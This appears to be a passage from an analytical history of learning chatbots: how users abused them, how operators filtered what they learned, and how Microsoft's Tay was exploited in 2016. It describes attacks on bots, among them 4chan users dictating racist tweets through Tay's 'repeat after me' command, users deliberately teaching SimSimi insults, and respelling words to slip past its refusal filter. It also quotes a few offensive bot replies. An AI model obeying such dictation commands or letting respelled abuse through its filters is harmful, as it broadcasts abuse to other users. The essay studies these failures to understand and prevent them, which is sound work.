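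XiaoBing, also known as XiaoIce, is a more plausible case, because Microsoft did reuse its conversations. Zhou and colleagues report that the bot drew replies from exchanges on social networks, forums and news comments, and from its own conversations with users, which had produced more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of its replies came from its past conversations. Microsoft removed pairs with inappropriate content and kept those that suited the bot's character, an 18-year-old girl. A wish to go to America could easily have passed both checks.

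Even so, the line could have come from a forum, or from the neural network that Microsoft had trained on the same pairs. If it came from a past conversation, XiaoIce itself might have written it. XiaoBing most likely repeated or imitated a wish that some Chinese internet user had once expressed, but there is no good evidence that QQ users taught it the line, let alone that they did so to embarrass Tencent.

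The changes after the withdrawal are easier to see. Reuters asked BabyQ several times on its developer's website whether it liked the party, and the bot replied, "How about we change the topic". The version of XiaoBing on WeChat, Tencent's other messaging app, answered political questions by saying it was "too young to understand".

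## What people typed to the bots

Researchers have found plenty of abuse and sexual talk in what people typed to Jabberwacky, Cleverbot and SimSimi, though less than some often-repeated figures suggest.

### One day of Jabberwacky

De Angeli and Carpenter took their sample from Monday 22 November 2004, when Jabberwacky's chat page had 716 visits. They removed 200 visits that had no conversation. They then took all 103 conversations in which the user had typed more than 20 messages, and a random 43 of the shorter ones. These 146 conversations contained 12,053 sentences. That total probably includes the bot's lines, because users typed an average of 41 messages per conversation, and counting one bot reply per message gives 146 × 41 × 2, or 11,972.

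The researchers analysed only what the users had typed and dropped ten conversations that were mainly in other languages. They reduced each word to its stem, so that "insults" and "insulting" counted as one, and found 2,625 different stems. Users had typed 147 noun, verb and adjective stems at least ten times, not counting grammatical words such as "you" and "would". About 10% of these, or some 15, were insulting or offensive.

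Users typed "like" 189 times and "idiot" ten times, but each counts as one stem, so a share of stems differs from a share of the words typed. Tysome (2006), in *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence*, a news report in Times Higher Education, confused the two and wrote that 10% of the words used were offensive.

The true share was probably closer to 1%. De Angeli and Carpenter give counts for seven of the offensive stems: "the F word" (70), "sex" (39), "liar" (22), "stupid" (19), and "dumb", "idiot" and "vagina" (ten each), for a total of 180. At 41 messages per conversation and about five words per message, users typed roughly 28,000 words in the 136 English conversations, so these seven stems made up 0.6% of the words. If the other eight or so stems were equally common on average, the total would be about 1.4%. Obscenities that users typed fewer than ten times, including unusual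 misspellings, would add a little more.

De Angeli and Carpenter also found 14 conversations that were mainly about hard-core sex, which they give as 11% of the English sample, though 14 out of 136 is 10.3%. Among all the people who talked to Jabberwacky that day, the share who came mainly for sex was probably higher than 11%, because the sample underrepresented short conversations. The sexual conversations averaged only ten turns, so most of them must have come from the shorter group, and the researchers had sampled only about a tenth of that group.

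Short conversations gave Jabberwacky few lines to store. Fourteen conversations of ten turns each come to 140 messages, about 2.5% of what the English-speaking users in the sample typed. The share for the whole day would be higher, because the sample left out most of the short conversations.

Jabberwacky's filtered replies did little to encourage sexual talk. When one user proposed sex, the bot asked whether they wanted to "debate it philosophically". Users continued anyway, in what De Angeli and Carpenter call "dirty soliloquies".

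De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, reported the same 10% and 11% for Jabberwacky. They almost certainly used the same logs, so their paper adds analysis but does not independently confirm the numbers. They found that users often broke the rules of conversation by being unclear or irrelevant, or by saying too much or too little. Users also repeatedly raised the question of which speaker was the human and which was the machine.

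The figures changed as other writers repeated them. Brahnam's article *Building Character for Artificial Conversational Agents* (PsychNology Journal, 2009) reports that 11% of Jabberwacky's logs contained verbal abuse, but that figure was originally the share devoted to sex. She also cites a rate of about 44% for students talking to a virtual teacher. Song and colleagues later cited the same two studies when they wrote that toxic language made up 10–44% of people's interactions with chatbots. The lower figure appears to be De Angeli and Brahnam's share of word stems, which is not comparable with the upper figure.

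### Cleverbot and instant messages

The Jabberwacky studies had no human conversations for comparison, so they don't show that people are ruder to bots than to each other. *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) compares 100 instant-message conversations between people with 100 exchanges with Cleverbot. People sent Cleverbot more but shorter messages than they sent each other, used a narrower vocabulary and swore more. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the results, profanity was nearly 30 times as common on average in the conversations with the bot.

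The thirtyfold difference in profanity sounds enormous partly because people swear so little in many ordinary conversations. If one word in 10,000 were profane in messages between people, a thirtyfold increase would raise the share to 0.3%. A handful of conversations can also heavily affect an average over 100. A minority of Jabberwacky users typed little except obscenities, and a few people like that among the Cleverbot users would have raised the average a lot.

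The two groups also differed in anonymity, since people usually send instant messages to somebody they know, whereas Cleverbot's visitors were anonymous. A fairer test of whether talking to a machine made people coarser would compare Cleverbot with anonymous chat between strangers, which can also be very coarse. For predicting what a learning bot will pick up, though, the reason people were coarser with Cleverbot matters less than the difference itself, which Hill and colleagues measured using messages Cleverbot actually received.

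### Millions of messages to SimSimi

Song and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 6,254,261 exchanges between SimSimi and 168,305 English-speaking users from 2019 to 2021. Nobody had labelled these exchanges as offensive or harmless, so there is no overall rate of offensive exchanges. The 25% they report comes from a separate set of taught pairs that SimSimi's users had voted on.

The closest measure of how often users typed offensive messages in ordinary chat is how often the bot refused to answer. In 319,059 exchanges, or 5.1%, the user's message triggered a stock refusal such as "I will not answer that sentence". This figure is rough because filters refuse some harmless messages and miss some offensive ones.

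Song and colleagues describe three main kinds of offensive language: insults, hate speech and sexually explicit talk. Sexually explicit talk was the most common, with users starting role-play. To find out what people talked about, the researchers searched for keywords on 14 topics and counted the five exchanges before and after each match as part of a conversation segment on that topic. Of the 561,878 segments they found, 47.9% were about sex, 20.5% were small talk with the bot and 9.8% were about food.

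The stretches averaged 18.3 exchanges, for a total of over ten million, which is more than the data set contains. Many exchanges must therefore have counted towards several topics, while those far from any keyword counted towards none. This means the counts don't show that people spent half their time with SimSimi talking about sex.

Some users tried to get past the filter by changing the spelling, for example by typing "sûck" after the bot had refused "suck". Song and colleagues looked at up to three messages after each refusal and found 26,930 such attempts, following 8.4% of the refusals. Nearly three quarters of the attempts got a normal answer. But the study counted a message as a respelling if it differed from the refused one by fewer than three single-character changes, so "hey" would count as a respelling of "sex". Some of these messages may have come from people who gave up and typed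 another short word.

Respelling swear words clearly worked often, and a word list cannot anticipate every variant. Song and colleagues built a detector that was meant to rely less on particular words. They trained it to treat a sentence as similar to a copy with random words hidden, so that it would learn from the rest of the sentence as well as from the swear word. They used Wikipedia comments for training and tested the detector on 10,000 sentences that users had taught SimSimi.

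The detector classified 74.4% of the sentences correctly. Labeling every sentence harmless would have scored 74.6%, because that share was harmless, but would have caught none of the offensive ones. Judging from the published averages, the detector caught about 80% of the offensive sentences and wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless ones, so half of the sentences it flagged were harmless. If SimSimi had used it to clean a store of sentences that was 25% offensive, about 8.5% of the remaining sentences would still have been offensive.

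The detector coped better with altered spelling. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the words in a set of Wikipedia comments, its detection score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell by 4.5%, compared with 8.2% for a standard language model trained on the same comments.

### SimSimi and ChatGPT

*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) compares about 8.8 million messages that people sent to SimSimi between 2019 and 2022 with about 611,000 that people sent to ChatGPT through WildChat, a free research service. ChatGPT's users are a useful comparison because they also know they are typing to a machine. The researchers scored every message with Perspective, Google's automatic tool for rating abusive language, and counted a message in a category if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for that category.

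| Category | Messages to SimSimi | Messages to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (general hostile or abusive tone) | 4.02% | 0.83% |
| Profanity | 2.98% | 0.48% |
| Insult | 0.55% | 0.06% |
| Threat | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Identity attack | 0.08% | 0.02% |

The headline rates, 7.72% for SimSimi and 1.39% for ChatGPT, are too high because they add up overlapping categories. The researchers' example, "You are an idiot", is counted twice, as toxicity and as an insult. The share of SimSimi messages in at least one category must be between 4.02% and 7.72%. On toxicity alone, SimSimi's rate was still almost five times ChatGPT's.

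The two groups differed in other ways. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers read their conversations, which may have made them more careful, and many wanted help with a task. The study had no category for sexual talk, so it might not have counted SimSimi messages that were explicit but not hostile or profane.

### Why people were rude to bots

Curiosity partly explains why people abused the bots. De Angeli and Brahnam found that users wanted to understand and test what Jabberwacky could do, and an insult is an easy test because a person would react to it. One user complained that its creators had built a program that "can't come up with a insult" and told it to get some good comebacks. Participants in a 2005 workshop on the subject, which De Angeli describes in *ABUSE*, asked how much abuse was simply people testing a bot's limits. But a test needs only a message or two, so curiosity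 doesn't explain why people kept up a sexual monologue for ten turns with a bot that was changing the subject.

De Angeli and Carpenter favoured a different explanation, that users were asserting their superiority. They argued that talking to a machine makes people more aware of being human, and that they then treat the machine as an inferior outsider. One user called Jabberwacky a slave and ordered it to give its name. Others called it stupid just after it denied being a program. De Angeli told Tysome that users sometimes seemed to feel that machines were a threat to humanity and "need to be put in their place". Brahnam likewise found that people reacted badly when a bot pretended to be too human.

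This fits the quarrels about who was a robot, but Jabberwacky helped provoke them by repeating its users' own denials. The word counts also suggest that superiority was not the main motive. "Stupid", "dumb" and "idiot" together occurred 39 times, as often as "sex" and little more than half as often as the F word.

In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, De Angeli (2009) concluded from several studies that people verbally abused bots regardless of the bots' purpose or appearance. Jabberwacky's habits therefore can't fully explain the abuse either.

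Anonymity is a better-supported explanation. In an earlier small study, De Angeli and two colleagues asked people to talk to a chatbot for a week and then hand in their logs. They were less abusive than Jabberwacky's visitors, who had no reason to think a researcher would read what they typed. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* describes anonymity as a major cause of uninhibited behaviour, though people may also be ruder because they cannot see each other. Visitors to a chatbot's website were usually both anonymous and unseen.

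Many people also enjoyed insulting bots. Brahnam retells the story of Lena, who had a degree in information technology and was embarrassed to discover that she had been chatting with a bot, Meg. Lena then found that she could call Meg a tramp "and get away with it", and said that she loved her. De Angeli doubted that fun could explain everything, but it explains the difference between SimSimi and ChatGPT better than superiority does. SimSimi offered nothing to do except play, while a person who wanted to feel superior to a machine could have insulted either one.

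The evidence that tiredness leads people to send harmful messages is weaker. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* links these messages to the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when lack of sleep might weaken self-control. But its figures for the five parts of the day add up exactly to the total rate, 7.72% for SimSimi and 1.39% for ChatGPT, so they must be shares of all messages, not rates within each period. A long or busy period would therefore have a higher figure even if people were equally rude at all hours.

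The most likely explanation is that people were rude mostly for amusement, and felt free to be because nobody could identify them and nobody would be hurt. A smaller number were irritated by a machine that contradicted them. None of these studies tested the explanations against each other, for instance by having the same people use the same bot both anonymously and under their own names.

### What a bot learned from this

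A learning chatbot could later repeat a user's insult to someone else, though the person who insulted the bot may have thought that nobody would be hurt.

Even a low rate of abuse can affect most users. Suppose a bot chose its replies at random from an unfiltered store in which 4% of the lines were hostile, about the rate of toxic messages to SimSimi. In a conversation with 41 replies, the average length in the Jabberwacky sample, a user would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.96⁴¹) of seeing at least one hostile line. If the share of hostile lines were 0.83%, the rate of toxic messages to ChatGPT, the chance would be 29%.

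Because Jabberwacky and Cleverbot matched their replies to the conversation, a polite user should have seen fewer hostile lines than a rude one. Filters would have reduced the number for both. The bots also learned from kind users. De Angeli told Tysome that some people treated Jabberwacky with compassion, as if it were a new friend.

If Hill and colleagues' results hold generally, a bot that learned from its users would also pick up shorter messages and a more limited vocabulary than people use in ordinary conversation. An obscenity filter could not correct these differences.

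Judging by what users typed, a bot trained on what people say to bots should end up coarser than one trained on conversations between people, but none of these researchers followed a bot's replies over the years. De Angeli and Carpenter studied a single day. The SimSimi logs cover several years, but they begin 17 years after the bot's launch, and nobody has used them to track how its replies changed from year to year. These measurements therefore can't show whether a bot became ruder as abuse accumulated or politer as its filters improved.

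They also don't show how much of what people typed was prompted by the bot. An experiment that De Angeli and Carpenter suggested would have helped. They proposed reversing Jabberwacky's filtering so that the bot could be as aggressive as its users, then studying the conversations that followed.

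## How operators contained what the bots learned

Operators had to decide how much of their users' abuse and sexual talk their bots could repeat to other people. They could stop a bot from learning a line, delete the line after it was stored, or block it when the bot was about to print it.

### Approval by a person

Richard Wallace, a computer scientist, did not let users add replies to his chatbot A.L.I.C.E., which went on the web in November 1995. Instead, a person known as the botmaster read the bot's conversations and wrote new replies where the existing ones were poor. Wallace calls this method supervised learning in *History of Alice*. A.L.I.C.E. was therefore a scripted chatbot, though its users influenced which replies the botmaster wrote next.

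A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000 rules, each pairing a pattern with a reply. An asterisk in a pattern stood for any words. The pattern "I NEED HELP *" matched both "I need help installing Linux" and "I need help with my marriage", and the bot answered both by asking the user to rephrase the request as a question.

Software that Wallace called Targeting searched the logs for messages that had matched these broad patterns. For the message about the marriage, it would suggest the narrower pattern "I NEED HELP WITH *", which includes one more of the user's words. It then showed the botmaster the message and a box for a new reply. The botmaster could write a reply, skip the suggestion or delete it.

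Wallace thought people were "simply too untrustworthy" to teach a bot facts directly, and he reported that many users tried to sabotage A.L.I.C.E. with false information. He compared a bot that learned from everybody to a child who goes out alone to learn language "on the street", and concluded that even an automatic learner would need an editor. He gives no figures for the sabotage, but Kevin Lenzo's trouble with vandals on IRC supports his account. A word list would not have stopped the falsehoods that worried Wallace, because a program searching for swear words could not have detected that "Edison discovered the X-rays" was wrong.

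Approval also let Wallace decide what A.L.I.C.E. said about itself. When users asked whether it was a person or a machine, it answered "machine", while Jabberwacky repeated its users' claims to be human.

Some of A.L.I.C.E.'s replies repeated part of the user's message, so they could include words that no botmaster had approved. If a user typed "My mother takes care of me", the bot could ask "Who else in your family takes care of you?" It could have repeated an obscenity typed after "my mother" in the same way, but only to the person who typed it. The bot also stored details such as names separately for each user, so one person's name did not turn up in another's conversation.

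This method took a lot of work. According to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), Wallace got up before dawn every day to watch conversations on his screen. He believed that about 40,000 replies would cover 95% of what people said to the bot, because most conversation is repetitive. He added 30,000 in roughly a year, or about 80 a day. The method also meant reading what people told the bot in private, including intimate details of their lives. He estimated that about half of A.L.I.C.E.'s users were under 18.

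Cleverbot received too much input for people to check all of it this way. Its users added at least 4 million interactions a day in early 2016. Reading one day's interactions at ten seconds each would have taken about 11,000 hours, a full day's work for about 1,400 people. Staff could have approved only the most common lines, but Cleverbot would then have lost most of the rare lines that let it talk about almost anything.

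### Filtering the store

Cleverbot's operator, Existor, saved users' lines, then chose which could enter the active data set, the 3 or 4% that the bot answered from. The company favoured longer, less repetitive lines and largely excluded swearing and explicit sexual references. Much of this filtering relied on hand-compiled word lists.

Most of the excluded lines must have been inoffensive. In December 2015, Existor had 1,565 million interactions in its unfiltered data set and 320 million in its active one. It says that 6.5% of the unfiltered interactions were also in the active set, but its combined total of 1,587 million implies an overlap of 298 million, or 19%. By either figure, Existor left more than 80% of the unfiltered data out of the active set. Even among SimSimi's teaching pairs, which users wrote on purpose, only about 25% were offensive. The active set's small size is therefore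 not evidence that Existor removed obscenity thoroughly.

Existor's word lists were more complete in English than in most other languages. Existor estimated that English made up only 28.7% of what visitors said to its bots in September 2015, barely more than Spanish. German, Italian, Romanian, Polish and Hungarian together made up another 31%. Obscenities in Hungarian, for example, were probably more likely to enter the active set than those in English, though Existor doesn't report how many got through in any language.

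Filtering a stored copy was more flexible than refusing to learn a line in the first place. If Existor added a word to its list, it could apply the new list to old conversations, and if a rule turned out to be too strict, it could restore the lines from the unfiltered data. It could do this only for the fraction of past conversations it had kept.

Cleverbot grew out of Jabberwacky, whose operator was filtering out bad language by 2005. Dictionary.com's *Slang dictionary* is therefore misleading when it describes Cleverbot as released "with no input or restrictions".

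Existor also tried to stop Cleverbot from learning from other bots. The company considered what users typed, even nonsense, an almost completely reliable record of how humans respond. That would not be true if the user was a program. The Creative Machines Lab at Cornell University had two Cleverbot avatars talk to each other, and they ended up debating religion. If Cleverbot had learned from that conversation, it would have stored its own lines as a person's answers. The same could happen with two text generators in an IRC channel.

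Existor says its servers had "various rules" against such use but does not describe them. The servers could have checked for messages that arrived faster than a person can type, or for conversations that went on too long. A limit on length would have excluded some valuable human users, such as one described by De Angeli and Carpenter who chatted with Jabberwacky for seven hours without a break and typed nearly 1,000 good-quality entries. Neither rule would have caught a person who copied lines by hand from one bot to another.

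### Freezing, resetting and reloading

An operator can also control a bot's learning without examining individual lines. Hutchens included several ways to do this in his 2018 rewrite of MegaHAL. "Ignore" stops the bot from learning from users but lets it keep talking. "Reset" empties its store. "Save" copies the store to a file, and "load" restores an earlier copy. Quitting without saving discards whatever the bot has learned since the last save.

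These options work equally well in every language and against any spelling, but they do not distinguish good input from bad. Suppose an operator saves the store every night and finds out on Friday that users began teaching the bot abuse on Tuesday. Reloading Monday night's copy removes the abuse and everything harmless the bot has learned since. If nobody knows when the abuse began, the operator has to guess which copy is clean.

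Freezing a bot's learning leaves earlier abuse in its stored data. A frozen MegaHAL could still print an old insult, or make a new one by joining phrases from different people. Freezing also stops a bot from learning anything useful. If Existor had frozen Cleverbot in late 2014, the bot would not have learned Greek.

### Deleting one phrase

Operators can easily delete a phrase if the bot stores what it is taught as pairs of prompts and replies. If a pupil has taught SimSimi to answer "Ida Marlow" with a remark about a goose in the attic, the operator can search for the remark and delete the pair. The same search will find any pair in which someone else may have taught the bot that remark under "Ida M".

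A Markov model does not store the remark in one place. Suppose a model that uses the previous two words as context has learned these four sentences:

- Ida keeps a goose in the attic.
- Ida keeps a diary.
- Tom keeps a goose in the barn.
- We found mice in the attic.

To delete the sentence about Ida's goose, the operator can subtract one from every count that it increased.

| Previous two words | Next words before deletion | Next words after deletion |
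|---|---|---|
| Ida keeps | a (2) | a (1) |
| keeps a | goose (2), diary (1) | goose (1), diary (1) |
| a goose | in (2) | in (1) |
| goose in | the (2) | the (1) |
| in the | attic (2), barn (1) | attic (1), barn (1) |

Before the deletion, a model starting from "Ida keeps" had a 44% chance of producing the remark (2/3 × 2/3). Afterwards it still has a 25% chance (1/2 × 1/2), because it can assemble the same remark from the three remaining sentences. MegaHAL's preference for keywords would change these percentages, but it could still produce the remark.

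The operator could remove the word "goose", but that would spoil the harmless sentence about Tom. To subtract the right counts, the operator also needs the exact words the user typed. Someone who complains about MegaHAL can quote only what it printed, which may combine several people's sentences.

*A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) describes Safebot, a bot that saves the teacher and date with every pair of message and reply it learns. Once other users have marked two or three of a person's replies as malicious (the paper gives both numbers), Safebot deletes everything that person has taught it.

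### Filters during the conversation

SimSimi's later filters also checked messages during chats. If a message broke the company's rules, the bot gave a stock refusal, though users could often get around this by misspelling a word.

Many offensive replies contain no word that a filter could look for. Song and colleagues give an example in which a bot was taught to answer "How are you" with a sexual proposition containing no rude words. In another example, the user describes taking a shower and the bot says it is getting in too, which is suggestive only in combination with the user's message. Two language models trained to detect offensive text misclassified these examples. They also flagged harmless exchanges, including one in which the bot answered "death" when asked about its biggest fear.

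SimSimi's company asks users to vote on whether sentences are offensive so that it can train better detectors. Users judge five sentences at a time, two of which have known answers so that the company can reject careless voters. More than 100 million sentences still had no labels in 2024. Getting ten votes on each would take over 330 million completed sets of five, because each set provides only three new votes. The company also has to repeat the work for each of SimSimi's 81 languages, since what counts as offensive depends partly on local taboos.

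SimSimi also had a "bad words" setting. IBTimes UK reported in 2017 that reviewers advised parents to switch it off, so it presumably allowed bad words when it was on. Such a setting does not stop insults that use ordinary words. When the site's reporter typed the name Suzanne, the bot answered "is gay". A pupil may well have meant that as an insult, but a filter that blocked the word "gay" would also block ordinary conversation about gay people.

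### Warnings and age ratings

Cleverbot's operator also relied on warnings. Tyler J. Scott quoted two notices from the bottom of the website's page in a review for his school newspaper. One told users that Cleverbot learned from real people, that "things it says may seem inappropriate" and that they used it at their own risk. The other, for parents, said that visitors never talked to a human and that children should use the site "only with oversight". Cleverbot's App Store listing also left it to parents to decide whether young people could use the bot, and warned that it might claim to be human.

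These notices took almost no effort to add, but they removed no offensive lines. They addressed the bots' false claims to be human, which a word list would not have caught, although Carpenter kept getting emails from people who did not believe the notices. The advice to parents helped only if a parent read it. Existor suspected that a significant proportion of its visitors were under 18 but had not measured this.

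Age ratings had a similar weakness. SimSimi was rated 17+ when it spread through Irish schools.

### User reports and suspensions

User reports can catch insults that a word list misses, but only after someone has seen them. The operator also has to act quickly, and the 15-day wait in Ireland was far too long.

Safebot handles complaints during the conversation. If a user types something like "Watch your language!", it can ask whether its last reply was offensive or just irrelevant. It removes the reply in either case, and adds offensive ones to a separate list. When somebody later tries to teach it a reply, it compares the reply's meaning with everything it has stored, and does not learn the reply if the closest match is on the offensive list. Rewording an insult therefore does not necessarily get it through. The list starts empty, so users have to run into some insults before Safebot can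 recognise others.

People can also abuse a reporting system by complaining about good replies. To guard against this, Safebot adds one point to a reply's score each time it uses the reply without a complaint, and subtracts ten for each complaint. It investigates only when the score reaches zero. This protects popular replies, but could also protect bullying. If Ida's classmates had called up the remark about the goose 40 times for fun, she would have had to complain four times before Safebot investigated.

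Chkroun and Azaria tested the system with 192 people. The first 93 taught a version that could not investigate complaints, and together they added 564 pairs. The researchers copied these pairs into Safebot, then had 52 new people talk to it and 47 talk to the original version. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated Safebot's language slightly more offensive than the original version's (2.11 against 1.74), but the difference was not statistically significant.

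The researchers suggest that people noticed offensive replies more when Safebot discussed them, and they report that its ratings improved over time while the other bot's got worse. The test was also weak, because only 16 of the 192 people behaved maliciously, even though the instructions had invited everyone to. Users correctly marked nine replies as offensive, so the reporting worked, but the experiment does not show that the reports made the bot noticeably more polite.

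The first four people in the experiment taught the bot 22 replies, which it later used 314 times. An operator who can check only some replies would therefore do best to start with the earliest. Chkroun and Azaria also propose giving children a slightly older version of the store of learned replies, so that other users can find the bad ones first.

Suspending a bot throughout a country, as SimSimi's company did in Ireland and Brazil, blocks even the insults that nobody has reported. But it also takes the bot away from everyone there, and it leaves what users taught the bot in the database shared with other countries. Unless the company also deleted what Irish pupils had taught SimSimi, somebody across the border in Belfast could still have read it after the suspension.

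### How the controls compare

The controls differ most in how they handle lines that contain no rude words. The table shows each control's likely effect on three kinds of line, based on how the control works.

| Control | Obscenity in English | Politely worded insult about a pupil | "No, I'm a human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every reply | Stops it | Stops it if the botmaster realises the pupil is real | Stops it |
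| Word list | Stops the usual spellings | Misses it, unless the list includes the pupil's name | Misses it |
| Freezing | Stops new ones only | Stops new ones only | Stops new ones only |
| User reports | Remove it after someone sees it | Remove it after someone sees it | Rarely remove it |
| Warning | Leaves it in place | Leaves it in place | Tells users it is false |

Jabberwacky is the main evidence that filtering could keep a learning chatbot polite. De Angeli and Carpenter describe the filtered bot as generally "well-behaved", but Carpenter was judging his own bot, and their paper counts offensive words only in what users typed. The logs contained both sides of the conversations, so counting offensive words in the bot's lines would have been a much better test.

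One user's complaint supports Carpenter's description. The person who told Jabberwacky to get some good comebacks was complaining that it could not insult anyone, and had no reason to flatter its maker. SimSimi, which also learned from an often abusive public, is a less exact comparison. In 2016 a writer for The Next Web found most of its replies extremely rude or even racist. But that was one writer's impression, and SimSimi's users could deliberately teach it insults, which was harder to do with Jabberwacky.

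Carpenter's filters worked less well against hostility without swearing. De Angeli and Carpenter admit that Jabberwacky sometimes answered taunts in kind and was occasionally controversial without provocation. In August 2005, when a user asked for its address, it replied that the user would kill it if it answered. The user then threatened to hunt it down, and the bot soon answered another death threat with "Good." None of the bot's lines contained an obscenity. The filters also let through its claims to be human, which made some users angrier.

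Users kept abusing Jabberwacky even though it was mostly polite to them. The filters controlled only what the bot repeated, so the continued abuse does not show that they failed. They may have reduced it, but nobody compared the filtered bot with an unfiltered one. Because some users remained abusive, Carpenter had to keep filtering what they typed.

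## Tay and its successors, 2016 to 2022

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. By then, Rollo Carpenter had been filtering what his bots repeated for more than ten years. Microsoft had filters too, but Tay posted racist and antisemitic tweets on its first day, and the company withdrew it after about 16 hours. Users got Tay to post racist text, much of which they dictated word for word. There is little evidence about what the bot learned from them, although the usual account is that Twitter taught it to be racist.

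### What Microsoft released

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding". Microsoft said on its website that the team had built Tay from "relevant public data" that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", as quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Improvisational comedians also helped build it. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

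Microsoft's team had prepared Tay for some controversial topics. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay had ready-made replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. After Microsoft withdrew Tay, Peter Lee, a research executive at the company, wrote that it had done "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions.

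Tay went online on 23 March and posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. Shortly after midnight it signed off with a tweet about humans needing sleep. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who had provoked them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*.

The company's explanation changed over the next two days. It first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", then blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Lee apologised and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but described what had happened as a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which he did not identify.

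Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so it was probably answering itself. IRC programmers had guarded against similar loops years earlier by having bots ignore each other's messages.

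### "Repeat after me"

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever they typed next. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out how people discovered this. Members of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours provoking the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. If Thomas's times are in the same time zone as the midnight sign-off, people had about seven hours to use the instructions.

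When users told Tay to repeat a line, it posted the line publicly from Microsoft's account, and a screenshot that left out the command made it look like the bot's own opinion. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and pretending the tape recorder is alive. The same prank would have worked poorly on Cleverbot, because only the person typing the line would have seen the reply.

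Nobody has published a count of the dictated tweets. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones, but he called the examples he posted a "small non-random sample". The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that "many" of the nastiest were copies, while Business Insider said "some — but not all" were. Dictation probably explains most of the worst tweets, but these descriptions are too vague to give a percentage.

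Thomas first claimed that the dictated words also entered Tay's language system, so that the bot could reuse them with other people. He withdrew the claim the same day, after looking for examples and finding none. He had no access to Tay's code, so he could not rule it out.

In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), Thomas inferred that the command came from the freely available scripts of Richard Wallace's chatbot A.L.I.C.E. One published set of those scripts had rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When Thomas tried a live version of A.L.I.C.E., it answered "repeat after me" with three dots but repeated what he typed after "repeat this". This is weak evidence, since any programmer could write such a rule in minutes. If he was right, though, Tay's most notorious tweets came from a feature of a scripted chatbot, and switching off Tay's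 learning would not have stopped them.

### Did Tay learn racism in a day?

Tay also produced offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. The most quoted came in an otherwise dull conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter teased Tay for not saying whether it preferred Katy Perry's or Taylor Swift's music, and Tay replied that Swift "rapes us daily". In another widely reported exchange, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered, "It was made up".

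Any of these could have come from that day's users or from the public data Microsoft started with. The Gervais tweet looks like phrases about religion, Hitler and a comedian joined together, much as MegaHAL joined sentences at shared words. Tay could have produced it without learning any of it from Twitter users. MIT Technology Review blamed a training set full of nasty tweets but gave no evidence of what the set contained. The Holocaust answer is short enough to fit almost any question about whether something happened.

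The story of a friendly bot turning into a Nazi comes largely from screenshots. The Verge reproduced a tweet saying that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" within 24 hours. The same article reports that during a 15-hour period Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also wrote "i love feminism now". Tay also gave opposite opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and according to the article nobody had asked it to repeat either one. If Tay had drifted, its hostile answers should have become more common through the day, but the article doesn't give their order. The contradictions look more like Jabberwacky's, which arose because it drew on many people who disagreed.

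Jesse Walker (2016) argued in Reason that the repeat command was only part of the problem, because Microsoft had also programmed Tay to learn from its conversations. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, likewise wrote that the system put users' text into its replies and tweets. In his article *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), he objected to calling this "learning", since the program only recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words. It would still make Tay a learning chatbot by the definition used here. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine", which would suggest retrieval. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how quickly a user's words could reach someone else.

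A much smaller bot provides better evidence that this kind of drift can happen quickly. Thomas quotes a programmer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic person. He left the bot running, and after a few months of conversation with other people it was still racist, but much less so. The source is only a comment on a web forum, but the programmer could see who had typed what, and nobody has published logs like that for Tay.

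Tay therefore probably learned some racist language from Twitter that day, but this is unproven. According to a later retelling in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, Tay "internalized" the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its example is again the Gervais tweet.

### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

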